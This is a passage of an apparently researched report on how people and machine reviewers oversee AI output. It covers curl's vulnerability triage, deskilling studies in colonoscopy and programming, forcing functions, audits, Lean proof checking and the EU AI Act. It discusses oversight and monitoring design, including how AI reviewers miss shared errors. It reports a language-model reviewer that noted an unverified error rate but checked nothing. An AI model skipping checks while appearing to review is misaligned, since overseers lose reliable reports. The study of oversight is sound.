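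These figures can't show how many real vulnerabilities the team wrongly dismissed. Wrong dismissals are less of a risk here than when a chemist rejects compounds, because the team usually still fixes findings that it downgrades to ordinary bugs. Anyone who disagrees with the team's decision can also appeal through the international system that catalogues vulnerabilities.

Most recent findings have been minor, but Stenberg writes in his weekly email of November 14, 2026 that Anthropic had found a high-severity vulnerability in curl, which is why the project joined the scanning service. As of May, the project had not published a vulnerability that serious since October 2023. A team that ignored machine-written reports to save time would therefore have missed at least one important report. It would also have had almost nothing to read, because Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that every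 one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

The project has instead tried to control the flow of submissions. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Since late October, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but explains that the key maintainers were at the limit of what they could manage. The project also began to receive many more code changes made with AI, and he suspects that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

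Maintainers still approve every contribution, with AI reviewers as an aid. On December 5, 2026, four days before a release, they had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish when 25 more findings arrived from Anthropic's scanner. All 25 were rated low in severity, so the team put them aside until after the release. If the scanner assigned that rating, as it did for the previous batch, the maintainers were relying on it to decide what could wait. Most of the scanner's mistakes in that earlier batch overstated the severity of faults.

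## Do experts lose the skills they need to judge machine output?

curl's maintainers can judge a machine-written report because they know the code from writing and repairing it themselves. If machines take over that work, people may lose the practice that taught them to check it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating industrial plants erodes skills their operators still need. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on skills that operators used to keep up by running the plant by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, but without practice becomes more like a beginner, who overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet operators usually have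 to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of people monitoring automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by controlling the plants manually. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

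How far this applies to screening depends on how much practice the machine takes away. A radiologist who reads scans with AI still looks at scans all day, whereas a developer who only approves an agent's code may stop writing any. People can also do worse without a machine for reasons other than lost skill:

| What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Experts do worse unaided after long use of the machine, even when they try hard |
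| Never acquiring a skill | People who learned with the machine do worse unaided than people who learned without it |
| Relaxing effort | People do worse when they expect or have got used to help, and recover once they adjust to working alone |

### The Polish colonoscopies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

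The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before exposure to AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of doctors' skills after exposure to AI and found no other direct evidence.

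Although the study took place within a randomised trial, its main comparison was not randomised. The trial's schedule determined which patients had AI once it was introduced, but not whether patients came in autumn or winter. A group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell that winter even without it.

The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were not necessarily busier, because the extra examinations used capacity freed from screening, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

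When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). But they did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had been referred, so they could only partly adjust for differences between the groups.

On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it in the autumn, though the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the autumn rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had become less thorough even when using the AI, or the AI helped less than expected and the winter patients had fewer adenomas.

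The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and by about 1 and 4 points at the two centres where it was lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the larger falls, since a group that does unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next.

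Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors probably didn't lose their skill through lack of practice. In the later period, each performed an average of 34 of the study's unaided colonoscopies and about 39 with AI, compared with 42 unaided ones before. The drop in unaided procedures is small for someone who has done thousands. It is more plausible that the doctors made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

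### The critics and the reply

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skills. If software reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less attention on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

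The Polish data neither support nor refute this idea. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per unaided colonoscopy. That may mean doctors missed mainly less important growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the study's detection rate left out serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer. They also worried that trainees who wait for the software's marks might never learn to search systematically. Budzyń and two of his colleagues agreed that the effect could be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

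### Longer follow-up

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in their skills. The centre installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed kept improving at unaided work, while the others showed no significant change.

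Three years of practice could have improved the doctors' detection enough to hide some harm to their skills from using AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The study also excluded beginners. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that AI would have made little difference to finding cancers that averaged about 2 centimetres across. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are more likely to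 explain the gap. But if such differences remained after matching, they could have affected the adenoma results too.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

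| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting value, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which tired or inattentive doctors might be most likely to miss.

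Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the doctors' unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit doctors trying less hard better than it would fit lost skill. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced ones had an average of 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

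None of these studies firmly shows that experts lose a skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his colleagues cite aviation research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying. That is closer to the loss Bainbridge described, because an autopilot does the flying that pilots would otherwise practice.

### Learning with a machine's help

The small studies of medical training so far do not support Levartovsky and Kopylov's worry about trainees, though it is plausible. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against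 7.1%). These percentages are precise because they come from 6,000 patients, but with only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference.

Studies of radiology trainees have had mixed results:

- In *Learning from the machine*, eight residents interpreted 500 chest X-rays, and one group had AI as a second reader for 200 of them. The study concluded that AI was not an effective learning tool. With so few residents, it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.
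- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with software scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone.
- *Artificial intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of medical students. Training with AI helped them to recognise hip fractures after 100 cases, but made no significant difference to reading chest X-rays after 15.

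The effect on learners' skills may depend on whether the AI gives feedback on their own attempts or does the work for them. With an AI second reader, trainees decide first and can then discover their mistakes, whereas a programming assistant can write the whole answer.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 developers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical developer who worked without AI would outscore about three-quarters of those who had it. With 52 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

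The experiment is evidence about failing to acquire a skill, because no participant knew the library beforehand. InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic, Tom Smykowski, who says the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more experience. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for newer coding agents, which improved productivity but harmed understanding.

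*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can test what people can do unaided, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they have learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tried to address this problem by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limits on AI, and linking their records to the entrants in two competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. Both kinds of user can produce the same work on the practice site, so an employer who saw only their AI-assisted output could not tell which was which. But Yao did not assign people to either way of using AI, so the results may instead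 reflect more able or ambitious programmers choosing to practise more.

### Trying less hard

Unaided performance can also fall within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 as an assistant while they worked through a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

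| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Effect on solving (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI helped weaker participants pass that test. About 26% of the control group were left out of the analysis, compared with 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably more able than the remaining AI participants. The second experiment fixed this problem by excluding people based on a test they took without AI at the start, and the effect was less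 than half as large. In that experiment, the difference in how often the two groups skipped problems could be due to chance.

These experiments do not show people losing a skill, because adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues emphasise reduced persistence, but skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. Those participants may have been less careful, or they may have been less practised than the control group, who had just worked through the earlier problems by themselves and seen the correct solutions to any they got wrong. The experiments therefore don't separate reduced effort from missed learning.

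How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned. The 37 people who had access to it but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, so more able or motivated people had probably chosen to use it less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, an August 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar problem. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, but people who found the puzzles hard may have asked for help more often.

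These participants were not experts, and nothing was at stake for them. The closest evidence for experts is an experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Eye-tracking research on colonoscopy also suggests that doctors search less when they use AI. People can regain effort faster than a lost skill, but only if they realise they need to try harder.

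### Doing the task and judging the result

Most of these studies measure whether people can do a task unaided, not whether they can judge a machine's work. The two skills partly overlap in colonoscopy, because a doctor has to search the bowel as if working alone to catch a growth that the software missed. But dismissing a false mark requires telling a growth from a harmless fold of tissue, and a doctor who sees the software's marks every day may get more practice at that than before.

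A programmer can be slow at writing code but good at spotting problems in it. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic explains that the quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because these seemed most important for overseeing AI-written code. The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging. This is the most direct evidence here that learning with AI can weaken the ability to judge its output, although the developers answered quiz questions rather than reviewing real changes.

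In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight radiology residents judged AI output. The residents scored the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI and some without. They made smaller errors with AI and generally resisted its suggestions when these were badly wrong. The researchers call this resilience to deskilling, but they did not test whether months of using AI would change the residents' judgement. That would require testing the residents on similar AI errors before and after a long period of use.

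Bainbridge also described it as "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. Keeping experts in practice would not solve this problem, because even a fully practised operator may not know which of the computer's decisions to reject and can only judge whether they seem broadly acceptable.

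## Which changes to the reviewing process help?

Practice alone may not make people good judges of a machine's work, but an organisation can change how they review it. It can control when reviewers see the machine's answer and add other checks, including mechanical ones. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but others are still little more than proposals.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

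A reviewer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's answer can't simply copy it. Many approved AI products for medical imaging work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. The radiologist reads the images alone, then reviews them again with the AI's results.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar approaches on 199 people recruited online. Participants tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", a step meant to make them think. Depending on their group, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see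 it. The table shows how often each group chose the right ingredient.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion shown after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

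Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people use good suggestions less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the results the same way. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time with a forcing step and about 72% without one. At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

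Experts who decide before seeing the AI's results show a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results with the image, and the other recorded provisional diagnoses first. On the findings that experts usually agree about, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings, the loss outweighs the gain. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others, too close to tell apart, while the AI alone scored 94%.

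Deciding first took the vets no longer, but it made them reluctant to change their answers. They did so in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study followed a wrong rating about a third of the time, even after deciding first. The tasks may explain the difference, because moving a rating by one category is a smaller change than reversing a yes-or-no answer, as the vets had to do.

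When the AI is good, reviewers may do better if they see its opinion before forming their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with clinicians using a customised version of GPT. Total scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

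Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't. Their participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

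Having experts decide before they see the machine's suggestion makes most sense where the machine is often wrong, or where following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than ignoring a right one. It also leaves a record of the expert's independent judgment, which helps an employer tell which mistakes the machine caused.

### Confidence ratings and explanations

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people did no better when the AI reported its confidence along with an explanation than when it gave only an explanation, even though confidence reports could direct reviewers to the cases that need more attention.

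One reason may be that people respond to a simple signal and neglect the number behind it. The vets could see the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, and a red triangle marked any finding at 60% or above. Those who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of the findings with a confidence of 60–65%, but only 20% of those at 55–59%. The evidence in the two groups was nearly the same, and the triangle accounted for most of the difference.

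A rating from another source may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy score based on the average rating from three models of other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both kinds of information together, the trial can't show which one helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

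Explanations help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a maintainer can check a security report by running an included short program that triggers the crash. A page of plausible reasoning doesn't make checking easier, because someone has to check the reasoning too.

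Explanations that are hard to check may do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate language models' accuracy. The heat maps that seemed to help Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists may have been unusually informative, for the reasons given earlier.

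### Planted test cases

Many airports test their baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners how they did. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the software makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance.

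Employers have good reason to measure how many planted cases their reviewers catch. Evans and colleagues planted cancers among the cases radiologists read in the clinic and found that the radiologists missed 30% of them. But an employer needs a fair number of planted cases to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

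Planting cases is less certain to make people better at catching real ones. The argument that it does rests partly on the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, which *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes in baggage screening. But *XRIndex*, which presents a test for selecting screeners, notes that rarity seems to change how readily screeners report a threat, not how well they distinguish threats from harmless items. If so, planted cases would improve detection but also increase false alarms.

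Raising prevalence also requires planting many faulty outputs. In a stream of 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, a manager would have to add about 89 faulty ones to raise the share of faults from 2% to 10%, or 960 to raise it to 50%. The few cancers that Evans and colleagues planted barely changed prevalence.

Feedback on planted threats could help screeners more than the number of planted threats does. In the laboratory, the feedback that strengthened the prevalence effect mostly confirmed that there was no target. Feedback on planted threats tells screeners about targets they missed, so it may counteract the effect.

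Planted cases add reviewing time, and someone has to remove every one afterwards so that no planted bug reaches users and no hospital recalls a healthy woman because of a planted cancer.

### Smaller batches and unaided practice

Little direct evidence supports smaller batches. Splitting a large code change into pieces did not help developers find more defects, and mammogram readers' ability to detect cancer declined little or not at all over 200 cases. Daily workload caps have more support, because studies link busy shifts to errors, but those studies did not test a cap.

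Scheduled practice without the machine is also mainly a proposal. Airport security is again the nearest precedent. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to keep detecting threats well, and that international regulations require it. But this training teaches people to recognise threats in X-ray images, which is different from maintaining a skill that a machine has taken over.

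The studies of endoscopists did not establish a lasting loss of skill, so regular sessions without AI may do little for doctors who still examine every patient themselves. Such sessions could matter more for developers who would otherwise stop writing code. Patients examined without AI would lose any benefit it offers. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old cases, and they could check their answers immediately because the outcomes are already known.

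### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps by catching what the first one missed, so the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose each misses 40% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they find the same faults difficult and miss exactly the same ones, they still miss 40%, and the second salary has bought nothing. When each reviewer misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the general formula is:

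$$\text{share missed by both} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 28%.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In the worked example of 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, the first reviewer stopped about four sound outputs for every fault caught. An equally skilled, fully independent colleague would catch about five more faults and stop about 47 more sound outputs, or nearly ten for each extra fault. If the reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the colleague would catch only two or three more faults. The second review is therefore worth less than the first, which is a reason to send only the riskiest cases to two readers, as MASAI did.

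Reviewers, whether human or machine, are more likely to make independent errors if neither sees the other's answer. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases from their trial to see whether the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's initial ones. It did in 3% of cases when the AI gave its opinion first, and in 48% when it had already seen the clinician's answer. The clinicians may have taken this agreement as confirmation, although it was partly a result of the AI having seen their answer.

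People may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers of mammograms. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because, at the threshold the researchers chose, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

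When two reviewers disagree, someone also has to decide between them. When AI replaced the second radiologist in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the number of independent human readings fell by half, but the number of cases that needed such a decision rose by 38%.

### Random audits

An organisation that can't afford to check every proposal can check a random sample thoroughly. If a share *q* of all items are faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

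$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

If auditors find no fault in *n* items, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. They need about 300 clean audits to certify a rate under 1%, and about 300,000 to certify a rate under one in 100,000, so audits are a poor safeguard against rare disasters.

The rule is demanding even at 1%, because a single fault breaks the run of clean audits. A machine with a true fault rate of 0.5% would pass 300 audits in a row only 22% of the time. The rule also holds only if auditors miss nothing. If they miss 40% of faults, they need 500 clean audits to support the same claim. The result applies only to the kind of work they sampled and the version of the machine that produced it.

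Auditing rejected proposals would reveal good candidates that experts threw away. In the first worked example, the expert rejected 8,930 of 10,000 candidates. If a laboratory tested 300 of those at random and found no good ones, the rejects could still include up to about 89 good candidates.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an October paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the audit rule to determine when checking can stop. Checking is worthwhile only while the expected harm from unchecked errors exceeds the effort of looking for them. In the experiment, a full check of a short financial brief took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600, so checking stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 67 audits that find no errors. The model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts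 its error rate below about 2.1%. Review was therefore unnecessary given those times, but showing this required counting the errors.

Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong idea of the error rate. The reviewer was a language model, so the result is not direct evidence about people. It received 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure that Lijo had inserted, and could look up any of the nine figures in each brief. It caught all 12 errors when told the true error rate of 30%, but when told 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let nine errors through. It corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed one.

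By the experiment's accounting, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later harm. Telling the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. If people respond similarly, giving reviewers an outdated or understated error rate could be worse than giving them none.

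### Letting a computer check the work

Mathematicians can now avoid most of this trouble. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it.

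A proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, can be checked by a program instead of a person. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called a kernel goes through every step and accepts it only if a rule permits it. This check requires no understanding of the argument and no trust in its source.

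Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the day after its release, when several checkers in different programming languages had already accepted the proof. Lean has had a bug in its logic before, but two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

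People still have to confirm that the computer proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. The real theorem covers only positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No one could prove it, so its author would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass the check.

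The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

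When a computer checks a proof, the expert has to judge only the statement and its definitions instead of millions of steps. Most screening has no equivalent check. No program can certify that a molecule will bind to a protein or that a shadow on a scan is harmless, because logic alone can't settle those questions. A laboratory test can show whether the molecule binds, but testing each candidate costs money. For software, a computer can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification and confirm that it describes what users need. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

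### Machine reviewers as a first filter

Where no mechanical check exists, another AI can review proposals before people do. OpenAI's bug-finding model and Anthropic's automated check on commands were both effective in tests with planted faults. How much an AI reviewer catches depends on how much it checks. In a separate test, Lijo limited how many figures the language model could look up when reviewing briefs that each contained one error. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nobody measured what the automated reviewers caught at the software company that doubled its output.

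A filter gives human reviewers fewer outputs to check, and a larger share of those outputs are faulty. Suppose a filter flags 80% of faults and 5% of sound outputs, and people see only what it flags. In the stream of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would receive 65, of which 16 are faulty. A reviewer who still caught 60% of the faults they saw would stop about 10, fewer than the 12 they would have caught by examining all 1,000 outputs. To break even, the reviewer has to catch 75% of the flagged faults. That may be achievable, since the reviewer has about 15 times as long for each item and a quarter of the items are faulty instead of 2%. But nobody reviews the four faults that the filter misses, so the organisation should audit a random sample of what it lets through.

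The filter may also miss the same faults as the model that made the proposals. If that model has already checked its own work, the remaining faults are likely to be ones it can't recognise, and a second copy of it may miss them too. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, makes a similar point about people and AI. A final decision-maker can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't make the same ones.

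Using a model from a different developer should reduce the overlap in mistakes, but it is unclear by how much, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. The gain in Qazi and colleagues' trial is encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the trial provides little evidence about errors that models share.

An easier precaution is to keep the proposer's description of its work from the machine reviewer. Lijo cites a study of code review in which language models detected fewer problems when given misleading information about a change. Warning the models was not enough, but removing the information restored their performance.

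## What does the evidence mean for oversight that makes a human the final judge?

Lawmakers and AI companies often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and programming agents such as Claude Code can ask users to approve commands. Companies also train language models on ratings from people who compare the models' answers. A user who refuses a command prevents one mistake, but a rater's judgement influences how the model later answers everyone, so a rater's errors can spread to answers that nobody checks.

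### The legal duty

The AI Act's current rules on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers (the companies that develop high-risk systems) to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

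These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

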